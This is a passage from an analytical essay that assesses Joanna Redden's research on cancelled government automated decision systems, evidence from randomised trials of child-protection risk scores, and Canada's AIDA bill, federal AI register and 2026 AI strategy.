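Redden and colleagues rightly praise the German trial as good practice, but it counts as one cancelled system, just as robodebt does. The total of 61 therefore combines public disasters with cases where a government did almost exactly what Redden recommends.

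### Child protection and the evidence on the other side

The report also criticises software that predicts harm to children for producing false positives. Los Angeles County tested a tool called AURA on past reports of abuse and neglect, and its false positive rate of 95 per cent alarmed critics. Michael Nash, of the county's Office of Child Protection, feared that so many false alarms would overwhelm staff. In Illinois, a tool that the state used on real cases overloaded caseworkers with warnings, some of which gave a child's likelihood of "death".

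A high rate of false alarms is hard to avoid when the outcome is as rare as a child's death. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm, since offering a family unnecessary help does much less damage than unnecessarily removing a child. It also depends on how many safe families caseworkers would investigate without the tool, but the report gives no figures for this. Nash himself recommended that the county keep exploring predictive analytics.

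The second criticism is that these tools single out poor families. New Zealand planned to score children whose parents claimed welfare benefits, so the model would have overlooked children in families that never claimed. Redden's report cites researchers who warned that this could entrench bias and inequality. A minister cancelled the plan in 2015. Edwards, Gorin and Gillies, whose blog reposted Redden's Conversation article, explain that some groups of families appear far more often in the records of social security, social care and the courts. A model trained on those records treats disadvantage as a sign of danger, and so picks out some families merely because they are poor.

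That argument gives a good reason to expect unfair results, but it can't establish what happens when trained staff use a score alongside everything else they know. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, tested this with a randomised controlled trial at an American child protection agency, where staff chose which reports to investigate. The first time a household was reported during the trial, the researchers randomly assigned it to one of two groups. For one group, workers saw a risk score for every child in the home, with the highest emphasised. For the other, they saw no score at any point in the trial, even if someone reported the family again. This let the researchers compare having the tool consistently with not having it at all.

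Grimon and Mills report that, in the trial's sample of 4,681, hospital admissions for child injuries were 29 per cent lower where workers could see the scores. The benefits were greatest for disadvantaged groups, and the agency investigated or monitored Black children less, the opposite of what one would expect from Redden's critique. The workers also made better use of other information the algorithm drew to their attention, so part of the gain seems to have come from human judgement.

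A second trial supports the same conclusion. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, in the United States. When supervisors could see a risk score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps. The fall in reports may overstate the benefit, because a child who has left home is less likely to be reported again for the same parents' behaviour. Foster care is also a drastic step, and a count of referrals doesn't measure its harm to families.

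These trials are stronger evidence than any of the five child protection cases in Redden's study, because they compare similar families with and without the tool. But they don't vindicate Hackney, because the American workers were sorting reports that someone had already made, while Hackney's software searched council records for families who might need attention. Results also depend on the tool. Redden and colleagues cite the British centre What Works for Children's Social Care, which built and tested its own predictive models and found no evidence that they worked well.

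### What the cancellations can support

The study offers the least support for Redden's phrase "how often". Like the Data Harm Record, it leaves out the systems that governments kept, so 61 cancellations could mean that most automation fails or that hardly any does. Redden called the report the "first comprehensive overview" of cancellations in western democracies, but the report states that its list may not be exhaustive. The list stops in September 2020, so it leaves out everything governments have adopted and dropped since.

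Even within the list, the share of systems that failed to do their job is uncertain. Excluding the 18 bans leaves 43 systems that agencies had planned, tested or used. The report doesn't split the 31 cases involving ineffectiveness by stage, so anywhere from 13 to 31 of those 43 systems (30 to 72 per cent) could have ended partly for that reason.

The counts for protest and media coverage have a different weakness, which comes from how the team found its cases. It asked campaigners and researchers and searched the news, so it was most likely to find systems that campaigners and journalists had attacked. A department that quietly let a contract lapse would seldom appear. The team acknowledges that it is hard to establish how the press influenced a decision, and its figures can't show that journalists and protesters usually bring about cancellations.

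Cancelling a particular system also doesn't mean giving up on automation. The courts in Spokane, in Washington state, replaced their own tool for assessing defendants before trial with a simpler off-the-shelf one. Bristol dropped its risk scores partly because newer systems let it check claimants' earnings and benefits directly. New Zealand's police tested Clearview's face recognition, got disappointing results, and were soon reported to be setting up another face recognition system.

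The report also connects "a politics of care" with the half of its cases that ended before full use. Of those 30 cases, 18 are the bans, many of which campaigners won over several years. Only 12 are systems that an agency planned or piloted and then dropped. That's a small number to base an account of how careful governments behave on, although Baden-Württemberg is a very good example.

Redden's more modest conclusion still holds. Public bodies in several countries have bought systems that didn't do what they were meant to do, and some, like the Los Angeles police, used them for years without finding out. That justifies her demand that an agency prove a system works before relying on it, whatever the overall failure rate. The child protection trials strengthen her case, even though their results favour the software, because they show that an agency can get this proof while its staff carry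 on with their ordinary work.

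## Her call for public registers, a public say and law that binds governments

In the Conversation article that accompanied the study of 61 cancelled systems, Redden asked for proof that an automated decision system works and is lawful, notice and redress for the people subject to its decisions, and a way for communities to refuse it. She didn't say what these measures would cost.

### What each demand would take

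Proving that software is accurate is expensive because an agency has to investigate people the software has cleared as well as those it has flagged. Suppose a council wants to know how many frauds its software misses. If one claim in 100 is fraudulent, investigators would have to examine about 10,000 randomly chosen claims to find 100 frauds. At an hour per claim, that would take one person about six years, and nearly all the claimants would be honest. A smaller sample would cost less but give a less precise estimate.

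To prove that a system is effective, an agency also has to know what its staff achieve without it, so it must either record results before introducing the software or handle some cases without it, as the child protection trials did. Baden-Württemberg's four-year trial cost about €500,000, which is a lot for a small council, but not every tool needs that much proof. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, already sets stricter requirements for riskier systems, which agencies score using a questionnaire called an algorithmic impact assessment.

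A legal review is cheap by comparison, since most departments employ lawyers. The difficulty is getting ministers to listen, as the early legal warnings about robodebt showed. A review would probably have stopped the scheme only if the department had been required to publish it or to get it from someone independent.

To notify people, an agency must record which systems it used on which person's file. For a new system, it could then add a sentence to the decision letter, but older systems may not have kept this record. An agency can tell claimants that it used an ADS without telling them what triggers an investigation, which addresses a possible objection from fraud investigators that notice helps people cheat.

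Redress costs more, because someone has to reopen the case and many claimants will need free legal advice. It also depends on whether people can understand the system the agency bought. Redden mentions an agency that rejected a bail-setting system because it was proprietary, so neither defendants nor officials could have understood its decisions. An agency that wants to offer real appeals therefore has to require disclosure in its contract, and some suppliers may refuse or charge more.

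The right to rule out some uses is the hardest to put into practice. Redden doesn't say who belongs to the community or whether the government must obey its decisions. Several American cities have voted on face recognition, but it is unclear who would vote on software that checks a whole country's tax returns. Refusing a system also means losing whatever good it would have done, which could include preventing injuries to children if the results of the American child protection trials hold. The Canadian government has tried a much weaker version. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service* has a section on areas where participants thought officials should not use AI, but ministers remained free to ignore their suggestions.

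Redden calls the attitude behind all these demands a politics of care. She thinks that scoring people distances administrators from the public and makes it easier to stereotype people or presume them guilty. The early checks, responsiveness and outside review she has in mind can be audited, even if an attitude can't. Anyone can check whether a department finished its assessment before the launch and how it responded when a tribunal ruled against it. In the case of robodebt, the department failed to respond properly to about 29 such rulings.

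### The TAG register

People can't question a system they don't know exists, so Redden described a register as a "basic first step". Canada didn't have one, and her team spent two years building the TAG register with help from the Public Law Project, a British legal charity. About 95 per cent of its 303 tools belonged to federal agencies.

Redden said in the interview carried by CTV News that the records she worked from often didn't show when or why an agency had introduced a system, what data the system used, whether it had caused problems, or whether it was still running. The total therefore includes both working tools and finished experiments. The Department of National Defence had stopped using AI to shortlist and assess job candidates in 2021. The Public Health Agency had dropped a project that searched social media for warning signs of suicide. The border agency, which had been developing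 software to spot guns in X-rays of the mail, declined to give an update because details might make its enforcement ineffective.

At the time, the government's public list of algorithmic impact assessments had only 18 entries. A Treasury Board spokesperson said that the directive covers only AI with a "direct impact on individuals or businesses", and that many federal uses of AI have no such impact.

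This is a good reply for some of the tools. Fisheries and Oceans Canada, for example, uses AI to find marine mammals in aerial, drone and satellite images. Nobody would lose a visa or a benefit because of an error in that software, so a human rights assessment would be a waste of time. Not all 303 tools judge people, so the gap between 303 tools and 18 assessments does not mean that 285 rules were broken.

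In visa triage, by contrast, the immigration department's tools can find an applicant eligible but can't refuse anyone. An officer has to make every refusal, which is a real safeguard. But if two applicants have equally good cases and only one resembles the people the software has learned to approve, that applicant gets through this stage quickly while the other waits for an officer, who may wonder why the software didn't approve the application. The tools can therefore put people at a disadvantage without refusing them, so this is the kind of use that calls for an assessment.

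Other tools fall in between. The Canada Revenue Agency uses software to predict how a court would rule on a tax case, and the Office of the Superintendent of Bankruptcy uses AI to flag anomalies in insolvency filings for analysts to evaluate. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the effects of these tools are "direct", and outsiders cannot tell without knowing what staff do with the results.

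The directive has had some effect. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes published assessments from the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. But *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing the TAG register, that only 4 per cent of the register's 303 tools had a public assessment. That is about 12 tools, fewer than the 18 assessments on the government's list. If the two counts date from the same time, two years of searching for the TAG register missed about six systems whose assessments the government had published.

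Redden told the Canadian Press that the register showed how widespread AI was in government and how little the public knew about it. The register is better evidence of the public's lack of knowledge than of how widespread AI was, because her team could establish that hundreds of tools had existed but not how many of them affected anyone's rights.

### The case against AIDA

In their article for The Conversation that April, Redden and McKelvey used the register to support their complaints about AIDA's scope and the lack of consultation. They wanted Parliament to split AIDA from the rest of Bill C-27, which also contained new privacy law, and then send AIDA back.

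The complaint about scope is accurate. An announcement by the Prime Minister of Canada that month described AIDA as a law for AI in "Canada's private sector". The directive already covered government, but it is an internal policy that the government can weaken without a vote in Parliament. Executive orders carry a similar risk. In their article, Redden and McKelvey praised a White House executive order for covering government agencies, and the next president revoked it in January 2025. Their other foreign example, the European Union's AI Act, is harder to undo because it is legislation.

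Others had made the same criticisms. According to the article, the Canadian Labour Congress and two public sector unions wanted AIDA to cover government departments. A report from The Dais (2023), by researchers at Toronto Metropolitan University, McGill and Princeton, had also called for adequate consultation and for AIDA to apply to government institutions.

The prime minister's office said that the government had "engaged extensively with stakeholders". *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (Brandusescu and Sieber, 2025) reports that the government held no public consultation before it introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. It then held more than 300 invitation-only meetings on the bill, only nine of them with civil society. Sieber is an ally of Redden's rather than a neutral judge, and some of those meetings may have been about privacy instead of AI, but the figures still support the criticism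 that the government's extensive consultation left out the public.

The article also says that "only four per cent" of a new C$2.4 billion AI package was for AI's social impacts. The official announcement lists C$50 million to retrain workers, C$50 million for an AI Safety Institute and C$5.1 million for the commissioner who would enforce AIDA. These total C$105.1 million of the C$2,405.1 million package, or 4.4 per cent, which rounds to the article's figure.

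It is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because C$2 billion of the money went to computing infrastructure, and computers cost far more than regulators. Without that item, the social share is about 26 per cent. None of the six measures was specifically for checking the government's own systems, which is stronger evidence for Redden's argument.

Redden and McKelvey described part of this social spending as going to "vague existential risks", apparently meaning the Safety Institute. According to the announcement, the institute's job is to protect against "advanced or nefarious AI systems", including risks to specific communities; the phrase "vague existential risks" doesn't appear there. The remark is a passing complaint about priorities, and Redden and McKelvey don't discuss in the article whether AI could threaten humanity.

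AIDA was never redrafted. It died with the rest of Bill C-27 on 6 January 2025, when the government suspended Parliament. Brandusescu and Sieber blame the bill's flaws for the delays that kept it from passing. Businesses avoided a new law and consumers lost the proposed privacy reforms, but little changed for people assessed by a federal ADS, since AIDA would hardly have covered them.

### What the federal register shows

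Global News reported that Kara Beckles, a Treasury Board official, told the Canadian Press in September 2025 that the government had no "full and complete list" of its AI. This supported Redden's view that the government should keep better track. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published a first register that November, listing over 400 systems from 42 institutions. The register leaves out AI built into low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers.

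There is no good evidence that Redden's work caused this. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* says officials looked at practices in other jurisdictions, multilateral organisations and research to choose what to include. It doesn't mention the TAG register. The government also had its own reasons for wanting a list, such as stopping departments from building the same tool twice.

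The table compares the register with what Redden asked for in the article with McKelvey and found missing when she compiled her own.

| What Redden wanted to know or see | What the November 2025 register has |
|---|---|
| Each system's intended use | A short description and the expected results |
| When it started and whether it is still running | A date and a status |
| Its datasets and variables | Data sources for most systems, but no list of variables |
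| Procurement details | Who developed it and the name of any vendor |
| Results of audits | Nothing |
| Problems with the system | Nothing |
| An independent public authority in charge | The Treasury Board Secretariat is in charge |

The government itself had promised more than this. Open Government Partnership's *Publish a Government of Canada Artificial Intelligence (AI) Register* records a commitment to include how each model was trained, how officials check its quality and bias, and how they measure success. The first version has none of these, perhaps because officials compiled it from information they already had and sent it to departments for checking. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa calls it "a pretty rough set of data", but she considers it significant that the government decided to have a register at all. She suggests adding links to impact assessments,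 information about human oversight, and whether each system has saved money or generated complaints.

Scassa accepts that the government may have to keep some security and fraud detection systems secret. But she points out that the Dutch register has 13 entries on policing, including face recognition and predictive policing. The Canadian border agency may have good reason to hide exactly what its X-ray software looks for, but judging by the Dutch example, it could at least say whether it uses the software.

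Das and colleagues studied all 409 entries and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees and that 21 per cent, or about 88, used personal information. Another quarter didn't specify their data. The figure of 88 is a better starting point than 409 for anyone worried about systems that judge people, though it is probably too low.

A tool for employees can still affect the public a great deal. The border agency's Fuzzy Search helps officers flag high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the results, so a traveller can't tell whether a flag is a hint or automatically leads to a search. Das and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere, including little information on staff training or the system's uncertainty. They studied what departments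 wrote, not how officers work, so their results can't show whether the training is bad or whether anyone checks the flags.

They also looked for Chinook, software that the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications, and couldn't find it under that name. They don't know whether officials excluded it or listed it under another name. Officials may not consider it AI. The bigger problem is that the register covers only AI, while Redden asked for a register of automated decision systems, whether or not they use AI. Robodebt needed only simple arithmetic, so an AI register could have left it out.

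From January to March 2026, the Government of Canada asked the public how to improve the register. It promised to report on the answers that fall, but no report appears to have come out by early December. A second version of the register is due by the end of the year, and officials said in June that the draft was on schedule.

### The strategy and the budget of 2026

The government also consulted the public on a new national AI strategy in October 2025. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the department responsible, counted more than 11,000 participants. Geist (2026) reports in *An Illusion of Consensus* that they gave 64,600 responses to 26 questions, and that officials used four AI models to read the responses and identify common themes. The consultation was far bigger than any AIDA had received. But it lasted only a month, and a summary of common themes can easily hide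 how strongly people disagree. Whether it was "meaningful", to use Redden's word, depends on whether the answers could change the policy, which the number of participants doesn't show.

According to Riehl (2026), in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, the strategy came out on 4 June 2026 with C$2.3 billion in spending and few details about new privacy rules. Cynthia Khoo, a senior fellow at the Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, thought the strategy paid little attention to regulation or human rights and left individuals to protect themselves. Her argument, summarised in Citizen Lab's *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (2026), is close to what Redden and McKelvey had said about AIDA two years earlier.

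Another consultation, on AI transparency, ran from July to September. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) lists five topics, including how to track serious incidents and how to let people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Neither is specifically about government. The second would help someone talking to a chatbot, but a visa applicant whose file an ADS has sorted never interacts with the system, so would need the kind of notice Redden asked for in 2022.

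Meanwhile, Pringle (2026) reports in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that the November 2026 budget set aside C$1 billion for AI in federal departments and services, and that the government remains on course to cut the public service by 10 per cent by 2029. If the cuts reach the people who review flagged cases and hear appeals, departments could lose the human checks that Redden considers essential just as they need more of them. One per cent of the C$1 billion would pay for about a dozen trials of the new systems on the scale of Baden-Württemberg's.
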